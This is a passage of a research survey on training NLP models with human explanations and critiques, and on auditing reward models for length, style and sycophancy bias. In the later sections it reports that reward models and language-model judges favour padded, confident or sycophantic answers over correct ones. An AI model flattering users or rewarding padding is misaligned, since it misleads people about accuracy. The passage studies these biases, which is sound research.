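Within each family, the larger model usually gained more from explanations or lost less, but size had no visible effect across families. T5-large and GPT2-large have almost the same number of parameters, yet with 1,000 examples only GPT2-large gained on the hard subset.

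The second task, CommonsenseQA, consists of everyday questions with five possible answers. It has only 7,598 training questions, and the results were less consistent. With 1,000 questions, explanations raised T5-base's accuracy on the hard subset by 3.7 points, but they also raised its ordinary accuracy by 3.4. The other gains on the hard subset were about the size of their uncertainty. There may have been little to correct, since the search found only 43 shortcuts, and the highest z was 3.5. About one unrelated word in 44 would pass the threshold of 2 by chance, so some of those 43 may not be real shortcuts.

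### What the explanations contain

To test whether the content of explanations mattered, Ross, Peters and Marasović shuffled them among 1,000 training examples. On the hard subset, BART-large gained 2.0 points with the right explanations and lost 2.5 with shuffled ones. GPT2-medium gained 3.6 with the right explanations and did not change with shuffled ones. Extra text alone evidently did not produce the gains, although random words had helped in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The control may be harsher than it looks, because many shuffled explanations may have supported the wrong answer. Nothing in its description suggests that explanations stayed with examples of the same label. On HANS, two of the four models tested did better with shuffled explanations than with genuine ones. One of them, T5-large, gained 3.0 points with shuffled explanations and lost 1.1 with genuine ones.

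The ECQA dataset has three kinds of explanation for CommonsenseQA questions: why the right answer is right, why the wrong answers are wrong, and both in one paragraph. With 1,000 questions, explaining the right answer raised BART-large's ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points, but explaining the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1 and doing both lowered it by 2.3. For GPT2-medium, all three kinds helped, and the combined one helped most.

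Explanation length remains a possible cause of the harm to BART-large. Ross, Peters and Marasović argue that it isn't the cause, because cutting the longer explanations to 96 tokens did not remove the harm. But explanations of the wrong answers averaged 60 tokens, so that limit left most of them unchanged. They were still about twice as long as explanations of the right answer, which averaged 29 tokens.

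Crowdsourced explanations can also be poor. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied ECQA and CoS-E, an older dataset with the same type of question. They sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 88% supplied no background knowledge. About 45% gave away the answer and added nothing else, and another 44% neither supplied background knowledge nor gave away the answer. One worker's whole explanation for why a person would like a large house was "This word is most relevant". In a sample of 120 questions, raters found background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA explanations and 30% of the CoS-E ones, but 83% of the ECQA explanations also gave away the answer.

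Sun and colleagues then trained T5 models to read explanations as part of the input rather than write them. Their abstract reports that explanations for 5% of the training questions improved performance by 47%. This is a relative gain, from 40.7% to 59.9% accuracy on 59 questions, and the model was given a human explanation for each of them. The models had learned to depend on explanations, which would not be available in use. With none at test time, the same model scored 53.8% on the full set, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only on labels. Accuracy was 48.2% when every training question had come with a CoS-E explanation, and 38.1% when every one had come with an ECQA explanation.

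The better explanations also contained a shortcut. ECQA explanations discuss the right answer first, and models learned to use this order to pick the answer. A T5 model trained with 5% of the explanations scored 93.9% when the test explanations kept their usual order and 76.7% when their sentences were shuffled. Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling the sentences before training.

### Attention supervision on the full dataset

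Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, obtained small but fairly consistent gains with far more labels, using the whole SNLI training set of about 550,000 pairs and a BERT model with 109 million parameters. They turned each explanation into marks on the sentence pair rather than having the model write explanations. For example, "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" marks "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They combined these marks with the annotators' highlights.

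BERT's last layer has 12 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. The team supervised three of these heads with a squared-error loss. The table gives average accuracy over 25 runs. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of the label-only model's errors that the supervision removed.

| Test | Labels only (%) | Attention supervision (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
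| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 3.9 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 3.8 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | 3.3 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | 3.1 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | 3.7 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.6 |

All the gains are statistically significant, though the one on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for testing several datasets. ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for models, was too hard for either version.

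Stacey and colleagues point out that the gain on SNLI-hard is about twice the gain on SNLI as a whole, but the label-only model also made about twice as many errors on SNLI-hard. The supervision removed between 3% and 4% of the errors on every test except ANLI, whether or not the test targeted a shortcut. That looks more like a slight general improvement than the loss of a particular shortcut.

Supervising all 12 heads raised the premise's share of the attention from 23% in the label-only model to 51%. The original share suggests that the label-only model relied mostly on the hypothesis. The large shift in attention brought only a small gain in accuracy on SNLI-hard, where looking only at the hypothesis fails. This fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that attention can change much more than the information a model uses.

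The content of the explanations mattered. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy fell below that of the label-only model on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' film-review experiments, however, random words often worked nearly as well as human highlights. The amount of data may explain the difference, because noise that prevents overfitting is useful with a few hundred labels and probably unnecessary with half a million.

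### Which loss, and how many highlights

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared ways of matching a model's attributions to highlights. They trained a BigBird language model on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and full-length film reviews. For language inference, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI. Most attributions came from attention weights or from the input gradient multiplied by the input.

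The absolute and squared error losses penalize the difference between each word's attribution and a target of 1 for highlighted words and 0 for the rest. The order loss requires only that every highlighted word score higher than every other word. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for language inference, averaged over three runs.

| Attribution and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
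|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient, squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Gradient, order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |

No method significantly affected performance on the datasets used for training, but the methods differed on unfamiliar datasets. Absolute error worked best for reviews. The order loss was the worst of these methods on unfamiliar reviews but the best on MNLI.

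Joshi and colleagues report that the gradient method with absolute error produces significant gains on the three unfamiliar review sets, but their published averages and standard deviations do not support this. Welch's t-test, which they used, gives values of 1.4 to 1.6 for these sets, below the significance threshold of about 2.8, because the label-only model's results varied too much between its three runs. By the same calculation, the gradient method produces significant gains on MNLI with the order loss, squared error and two other losses, but not with absolute error.

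The MNLI gains still call for caution because the baseline was weak. It scored 46 on MNLI, while Stacey and colleagues' label-only BERT reached about 72% accuracy. The two measures are not identical, but the gap is large. The language-inference gains also did not extend to contrast sets, in which people or programs make small edits to an example that can change its label. A model is consistent on an example if it gets the original and every edited version right. The label-only model was consistent on 16.8% of the language-inference examples, and models trained with gradient losses were consistent on between 14.9% and 17.5%. For film reviews, training with the absolute-error loss raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5%.

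The team also tried replacing the highlights with a word list. They merged two existing lists of sentiment words and marked those words wherever they appeared. With absolute error and gradients, this gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on full film reviews, almost the same as individual highlights. The published paper reports that word lists did worse than individual highlights on contrast sets, but a fuller version by Joshi and colleagues reports that they did better in most settings, including absolute error with gradients (83.5% consistency against 81.5%). In both versions, word lists did worse on template sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation.

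If a general list of words like "great" and "awful" works as well as the words annotators choose, the gain probably comes from telling the model which kind of word matters. This is easy to do for sentiment, but no comparable list exists for judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether an answer is correct.

Highlights on only 5% of the training reviews appeared to be enough, giving scores of 92.4%, 94.3% and 96.5% on the three unfamiliar sets. These scores came from the best of five ways of choosing the reviews, which picked those where a model trained only on labels had no strongly influential words. With randomly chosen reviews, the score on full film reviews was 92.4% with 5% highlighted, 86.2% with 15% and 89.8% with 50%. There is no good reason for more highlights to lower the score, so much of this variation is probably noise. On the template sentences, no partial set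 of highlights beat training on labels alone.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how long the annotations took. Workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a review, 110 to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 to do both. Starting from 1,000 labeled reviews, half an hour of highlighting improved accuracy on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labeling. By their estimates, 16 highlighted reviews matched 615 new labels. They suspect that the new labels helped little at first because they came from different annotators. With 48 hours of annotation, labels and highlights together worked best on the contrast sets.

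### Why a closer copy of the highlights may not help

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, questioned whether matching human highlights more closely should improve accuracy. They used two BERT models in sequence. The first selects words from the text, and the second predicts the label with the other words hidden. The first can learn from human highlights, or it can learn to select as few words as possible while keeping the prediction accurate.

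The table gives accuracy in percent, followed in parentheses by the F1 agreement between the selected words and the human highlights. In MultiRC, the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. In FEVER, it judges whether a Wikipedia extract supports or refutes a claim.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BERT reading the full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
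| Selection without human highlights | 67.2 (22.2) | 88.3 (22.6) | 88.9 (40.6) |
| Selection trained on human highlights | 67.0 (46.5) | 90.7 (68.4) | 87.8 (58.7) |
| Best variant | 71.2 (57.1) | 91.5 (81.2) | 90.1 (59.6) |

On MultiRC, training on the highlights doubled agreement with annotators and left accuracy unchanged. On e-SNLI, agreement rose but accuracy fell. FEVER was the only dataset on which both rose.

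One reason is that a standard loss penalizes missing a highlighted word and selecting an unnecessary one equally, although missing a highlighted word lowers accuracy more. When Carton and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT only the words that people had highlighted in MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Removing about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated this gain, while adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less.

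The other reason is that some highlights don't contain enough evidence. In one MultiRC passage, Mandy likes making pictures of flowers, and the proposed answer says she likes making pictures of baseball. The annotator did not highlight the words about flowers, so a model limited to the highlights had no evidence against the answer. BERT mislabeled 26% of the MultiRC examples when it saw only the highlighted text. On e-SNLI, cutting the text down to the highlights lowered its accuracy from 90% to 74%.

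Carton and colleagues tried four remedies. The first gave missed highlights more weight in the loss, and the second selected whole sentences instead of words. The third tagged the unselected words as less important but left them visible. The fourth ignored highlights from which the model could not predict the label. The best MultiRC model used the first three and reached 71.2%, 3.1 points above the single BERT. Its score is somewhat inflated because it was the best of 72 variants, but the gain is too large to be chance alone. The gain on e-SNLI was not significant.

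Ignoring the insufficient highlights did not help on any dataset and lowered accuracy on two. It was meant to improve the model's selection on examples with good highlights, but agreement fell on those too, possibly because less training data remained.

All these scores are for test data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the models stopped using any shortcuts. The third remedy even removes a safeguard, because the second model can see every word and can therefore use a misleading one that the first model did not select.

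### Which conditions explain the disagreement

The language-inference results are the easiest to compare because they all use annotator explanations from e-SNLI. The table also includes a comparison from Stacey and colleagues, who rebuilt LIREx, an earlier system, with BERT models. LIREx writes an explanation for each possible label, then uses the explanations to choose a label.

| Experiment | Training pairs | How it used explanations | Effect in points |
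|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, Peters and Marasović | 1,000 | Wrote them after the label | Hard subset: about 0 to +3.6 |
| Ross, Peters and Marasović | 100,000 | Wrote them after the label | Hard subset: −2.8 to about 0 |
| Stacey and colleagues | 550,000 | Attention supervision | SNLI-hard: +0.8; MNLI: +0.9 |
| LIREx, rebuilt by Stacey and colleagues | 550,000 | Wrote them before the label | SNLI-hard: 0.0; MNLI: −0.9 |
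| Joshi and colleagues | Not comparable | Gradient losses | MNLI: +0.4 to +9.1; contrast consistency: −1.9 to +0.6 |

Explanation quality can't account for these differences, because the annotators' reasons were the same. It may help explain differences between tasks, but better explanations are not enough on their own. ECQA's explanations are far better than CoS-E's but still brought little improvement on the hard subset of CommonsenseQA.

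Model size explains only part of the pattern. Larger models did better within each family. But BERT, with 109 million parameters, gained from attention supervision on the full dataset, while larger models that wrote explanations gained nothing on the hard subset with 100,000 pairs.

How a method uses explanations matters more when labels are plentiful. With the same data and the same type of underlying model, attention supervision raised accuracy on MNLI while LIREx lowered it, even though LIREx had four times as many parameters and improved more on SNLI itself. Both methods that generated explanations did badly or no better than labels alone with 100,000 pairs or more. The comparison is limited because LIREx has a more complicated design and ran with only five seeds.

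Among models that write explanations, the amount of training data had a clear effect, probably because a label-only model relies less on shortcuts as its training set grows. The SNLI experiments of Ross, Peters and Marasović, which covered 36 combinations of model and training size, support this. In ten combinations, the label-only model scored over 20 points higher on the easy subset than on the hard one. Explanations narrowed this gap in eight of the ten and made little difference in the other two. In the remaining 26 combinations, explanations widened the gap in nine, narrowed it in six and made little difference in 11. Chance variation in the label-only scores would produce some of this pattern, but probably not all of it, since the gaps ranged from 4 to 36 points.

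This would also reconcile the results with those of Ludan and colleagues, who trained on 1,000 examples and found that explanations helped against a perfect planted cue but lowered accuracy when the cue was weak. Most of their GPT-3 models were also much larger, so cue strength may not fully explain the difference.

Adding labeled pairs reduced reliance on the shortcut more than explanations did. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 labeled pairs cut BART-base's gap from 25.4 points to 8.8, a reduction of 16.6. The largest reduction from explanations for any model was 8.5 points, for GPT2-large with 1,000 pairs.

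## What annotators' stated reasons contain and leave out

In most of the experiments so far, the shortcut was in the data and did not influence the annotators. They did not read a digit differently because of a gray square or judge a film by planted question marks. Preference labels are different because annotators may themselves like long, confident or flattering answers. When such a bias decides the label, the annotator's stated reason may contain the same bias, and training on that reason could then reinforce the shortcut.

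### Three ways for length to enter a preference

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A says to boil equal parts of water and vinegar, wait half an hour and rinse. Answer B gives the same instructions at twice the length, and the annotator prefers B. How much a critique can help depends on why the annotator prefers it.

B's length may have had no influence on the choice. B also tells the user to boil fresh water and throw it away before making tea, and the annotator may have preferred it for that advice. The critique would then be something like "B explains how to get rid of the vinegar taste and A doesn't." A reward model has to use the content of the answer to generate the same critique, so critique supervision could work as intended in this case.

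The length may instead be a disowned influence, which the annotator would reject on noticing it. In this case, B's extra text repeats the steps and praises clean kettles. The annotator skimmed both answers, thought B looked more thorough, and would write "B is more detailed" as the critique. The label is wrong by the annotator's own standards, but the critique still justifies it. Outcome-only training would teach a reward model to prefer the padding, and critique supervision would also teach it to describe the padding as detail.

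Finally, the annotator may think the extra length makes B better. B adds a paragraph on how limescale forms, which the user didn't ask about, and the annotator likes answers with some background. The annotator would write, "B is longer and more interesting to read." Whether length is spurious here depends on whose idea of a good answer the reward model is supposed to learn. Developers can't settle that question from the critique, but they can see that it arises, and then change the instructions or discard the label.

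The phrase "more detailed" is weak evidence that a longer answer won on content rather than padding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose equal numbers of longer answers won on content and on padding, and annotators call 80% of the content group and 60% of the padding group "more detailed". An answer described that way won on content 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% of the time, barely above the 50% baseline. If annotators name a specific useful fact for 70% of the content group and 5% of the padding group, an answer praised for such a fact won on content 93% of the time.

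### What highlights and critiques can express

Highlights, like the gradient penalty's masks, can't mark a property of the whole text, such as its length. Suppose that B is A written out twice. An annotator who prefers A could highlight the second copy, but every word in it also appears in A, and the only thing wrong with those words is that they are repeated. In a critique, the annotator can write that B says everything twice.

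Tone is similar. An annotator can highlight "Great question!", but a confident or condescending tone usually runs through a whole answer, and highlighting all of it doesn't identify the tone as the reason. An omission leaves nothing to highlight, and in the advertising example one of A's main faults was omitting the product's name. With sycophancy, even highlighting both the user's opinion and the answer's agreement with it wouldn't show that the answer agrees because of the opinion.

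A critique can also rule a feature out, as in "B is longer but adds nothing." The explanations that Ludan and colleagues used never mentioned the planted cue, so such a critique would be a more direct defense than anything in their experiments. But annotators can write one only if they notice the padding, which they are least likely to do when it has influenced them.

Chenhao Tan's work on the diversity and limits of human explanations, which Hartmann and Sonntag summarize, sorts explanations into three groups. The first gives evidence by identifying the relevant parts of the input, as highlights do. The second describes how the input leads to the label, and the third sets out step-by-step rules much like task instructions. A critique can do all three. Tan also warns that human explanations are often incomplete and subjective, and that people who can give the right label may be unable to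 give a valid explanation, because explaining takes deeper knowledge. For instance, an annotator might correctly sense that a proof has gone wrong but blame the wrong line.

Annotators' explanations also depend on the task. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who ranked two responses explained how the responses differed, while those who rated each response separately mostly explained why each was good. Critiques of single responses may therefore leave out the difference that would have led an annotator to prefer one over the other.

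### How well people know their own reasons

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarizes the best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons, an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

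One objection is that position may have acted only indirectly. If people looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse, they would usually end up with the last one. Someone who then denied that position mattered would be right about how they had compared the stockings, but still wrong to think the pairs differed. The experiment is also an extreme case, since identical stockings offer no good reason for any choice. Two chatbot answers usually differ, and an annotator who says they rejected one because it omits a required fact may well be right about their reason.

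Wu ran an experiment much closer to preference annotation, in which 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of those comparisons, the page asking for a justification showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

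These figures probably overstate how many people were fooled. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and some wrote justifications that fitted their original choice. People doing paid work online may also notice an error and decide not to dispute it. Wu cites pupil-size measurements from similar experiments, which suggest that some people detect a swap without reporting it.

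Even so, the experiment shows that people can readily write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. The justifications for undetected swaps resembled the genuine ones in length and writing time, so a developer could not filter them out by either measure. The experiment doesn't measure how often people give false reasons for choices they did make.

### Assertive and sycophantic answers

There is better evidence that influences that annotators disown affect their judgments of chatbot answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

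| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers (%) | Answers with factual errors, researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about style | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

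Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings from other crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is harder to interpret, because good answers may sound more assertive. They also found that people preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem.

These results matter for critiques because few annotators would say they preferred an answer for its confident tone. An annotator who misses an error in a confident answer is more likely to write that the answer is accurate. The annotator has then applied the right criterion incorrectly, and a reward model trained on the critique learns to describe confident answers as accurate.

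Specific criticisms may also follow from a general impression. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than answers shown with their own prompts, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A critique that lists three faults may therefore contain one that the annotator observed and two that the annotator inferred from it.

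*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature was associated with a change of more than about 6 percentage points in the probability of being preferred. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. The regression can't show that agreement itself swayed people, because it controls only for the other features on the list, as GPT-4 judged them.

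Sharma and colleagues then tested people directly on 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a user's misconception and two responses, one explaining the mistake and one agreeing with the user. The researchers had picked the agreeing response from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without web access. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

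The crowdworkers were judging responses to someone else's misconceptions, so they were not being flattered themselves. Those who chose the sycophantic response had probably found it convincing, and their critiques would have praised its accuracy. More critiques from the same people would not fix this, but annotators who know the subject or can look things up might. It is also unclear how often annotators would recognize sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they had not examined how people perceive it.

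### How HelpSteer3 collected its reasons

The main public source of human critiques for reward models is HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair. The annotators for science and programming questions needed a relevant degree or work experience. They could all search the web but not use AI tools.

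Each annotator first rated both responses for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and wrote 50 to 250 words about the helpfulness of each one. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The justification had to open with the verdict, avoid vague statements and avoid the first person. This last rule may encourage annotators to present a personal reaction as a fact about the response, writing "Response 1 is more engaging" when "I liked the friendly tone" would be more candid.

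The guidelines also specified when length should count. Irrelevant extra text was a fault in coherence, and missing information was a fault in correctness. Otherwise, length usually shouldn't matter, though annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good responses. Rules like these set an explicit policy on some matters that would otherwise be left to annotators' personal taste, but they can't stop an influence that annotators don't notice.

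Even a worked example can be ambiguous. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the previous dataset's guidelines, which compare two correct explanations of photosynthesis. The preferred one is about twice as long. The sample justification cites its style and formatting and adds that it gives additional facts. A reader can't tell how much the extra facts mattered, or whether the user needed them.

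### What the reasons mention

In HelpSteer3, about half of the justifications contain a word related to correctness, and about half contain one related to coherence, a group that includes formatting words such as "bulleted". About 31% contain a word related to length, and the three groups overlap. The length words include "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive" as well as "long" and "verbose", so the count mixes praise for content with remarks about length. This share was highest for programming questions, at 38%, probably because the guidelines asked annotators to check whether the code had enough comments.

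Such counts are unreliable. The HelpSteer2 paper reports that 4.0% of its justifications contain a length word, while the HelpSteer3 paper applies the same word list to HelpSteer2 and reports 46.5%. The earlier count used one justification per comparison and the later one probably used them all, but that difference can't plausibly explain a gap of more than tenfold. A language model used to classify the HelpSteer2 justifications instead labeled 23.6% of them as discussing verbosity.

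The same classification found that 5.9% of the HelpSteer2 justifications discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% discussed whether a response matched the user's views or writing style. Wang and colleagues take these low figures as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance worked. They may be right, but the figures measure only what annotators wrote, and they would be just as low if a confident tone had swayed annotators without their realizing it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to change a response's tone but not its content and see whether the preferences changed.

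*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects preferences about how AI agents handle private information, includes an audit of the annotators' explanations. The audit flags explanations that are generic, that discuss only one response, or that attribute a claim to a response that doesn't make it. It would flag "B is more detailed", but not a critique that quoted a sentence from the padding and called it useful. The audit tests whether a reason is specific and matches the text, but a reason can do both without having influenced the choice.

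Filtering out vague reasons has a similar limit. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues break the HelpSteer3 reasons into separate points and drop the generic ones before training a reward model on the rest. This removes a point such as "more detailed", but the preference it justified stays in the data.

A language model can also make vague reasons more specific. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), where people explained odd outcomes in images, human explanations averaged 2.29 on a five-point scale of specificity and a language model's averaged 3.46. After GPT-4o improved the human explanations, they averaged 3.63. This would be risky for preference data, because the model might replace an annotator's "more detailed" with a good argument for the longer answer, even if the annotator never thought of that argument.

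Written reasons are probably most useful for finding influences that annotators endorse. *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks people for their reasons and uses language models to condense them into a few named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. If one of these dimensions ran from brevity to length, developers could decide openly whether it should count.

### Whether asking for reasons improves the labels

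Asking for reasons might help even if no model trains on them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that people who must justify a choice examine the responses more carefully and so give more reliable labels. This is plausible, since an annotator who has to write something specific about the kettle answers may reread them and notice that B only repeats itself.

The paper cites the HelpSteer work in support, but that work doesn't test the claim, because neither of its datasets includes a comparison between annotators who gave reasons and annotators who didn't. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement between annotators to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying judgments.

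The HelpSteer2 figures show how much the last of these matters. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.489 in the raw data, although the team had asked every annotator for a justification. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. Keeping the judgments that agree is bound to raise agreement, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of writing reasons.

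Hosking and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. One group of crowdworkers checked each response for a list of errors before giving it an overall score, and another group gave only the score. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores correlated more strongly with the errors. Asking people to look for particular errors evidently changes their overall judgment. But the first group worked through the checklist before scoring, while HelpSteer annotators write their justification after choosing, when it may only defend the choice. The HelpSteer ratings for correctness and coherence are more like the checklist because they come before the choice, and they may improve the labels more than the justification does.

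Annotators could agree more and still share a bias. If three annotators prefer the padded kettle answer and a fourth notices the repetition and prefers the short one, the HelpSteer procedure keeps the first three critiques and discards the fourth, which is the only one that could have taught a reward model the difference between detail and padding.

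## Audits of length, style and sycophancy in reward models

Annotators may not know why they preferred an answer, but researchers can directly test what a trained reward model rewards. These audits provide the baseline for judging critique supervision, which also has to be compared with several defenses that reduce the same biases without critiques.

### How to measure a bias

The simplest audit scores many responses and computes the correlation between length and reward. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 for a reward model with ordinary training. Such correlations are hard to interpret because longer answers are sometimes better.

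The correlation between length and reward can also mislead when it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt get rewards of 3 and 4, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another get 2.5 and 3.5. The longer answer gets the higher reward for both prompts, yet the correlation across all four answers is zero. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the one that matters.

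A counterfactual pair helps show whether a feature causes a change in a reward model's score. The pair is two versions of one answer that ideally differ in a single feature, such as padding. A language model usually writes the new version and may change other things too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, which should share any side effects of rewriting.

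*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that sets style against correctness. Each prompt has one good response and one bad one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the chat portion, the bad response is a good one with a factual error inserted. A reward model compares every good version with every bad version, for a total of nine comparisons per prompt. Accuracy is called "normal" when the two styles match, "easy" when the good response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" when the bad response does.

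One example concerns Schrödinger's cat. A sentence that correctly called the cat an illustration of quantum superposition got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding an empty closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

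*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that a reward model called FsfairX is 88.4% accurate on easy comparisons, 75.7% on normal ones and 49.8% on hard ones. The corresponding log-odds are 2.03, 1.14 and −0.01. Correctness therefore adds about 1.14 to the log-odds when the styles match, and a difference in style shifts them by roughly 1 in either direction, so an elaborate style affects this model's choices nearly as much as correctness does.

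In 2024 a leading reward model scored only 46.6% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Scores have risen since then, but not by much for models of moderate size. In *BIASREDUCER* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues measured 44.6% to 60.0% for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model tested by Shinoda and colleagues reached 52.4%. RM-Bench is an imperfect test because its concise responses are summaries and may lose useful content along with the padding, but the more elaborate response in the hard comparisons is still the wrong one.

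### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They audited four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, and three general language models acting as judges. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 counterfactual pairs. "Skew" is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and "miscalibration" is how often it disagrees with the human majority.

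The reward models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. But people liked the lists too, so the models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of the list pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

Miscalibration on its own is a poor measure of bias, as the sycophancy results show. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each picked the sycophantic version half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on 50%. The difference in skew is better evidence of systematic bias, and by that measure these reward models were no more sycophantic than people. The general language models were more sycophantic, preferring the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time,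 against about 50% for people.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) also tested language-model judges for sycophancy. Their accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 88.5% on factual questions but only from 24.0% to 58.5% on preference judgments, which have no reference answer.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard because raters may share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working under the same conditions can cause such a bias.

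Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to see where the biases came from. When only one response used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, a feature's correlation with the reward model's choice averaged +0.36, while its correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12. This suggests that reward models turn mild patterns in the training data into stronger preferences, but the evidence is only correlational because the team did not train comparison models on data without those patterns.

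The link between a reward model's bias and its training data can be less direct for length. Li and colleagues trained their reward model on the Skywork data, where the preferred responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). The model still gave longer responses higher rewards. They blame the standard training loss, which they think makes the model learn simple patterns too readily. But a few very long rejected responses could produce those averages even if the longer response was preferred in most pairs.

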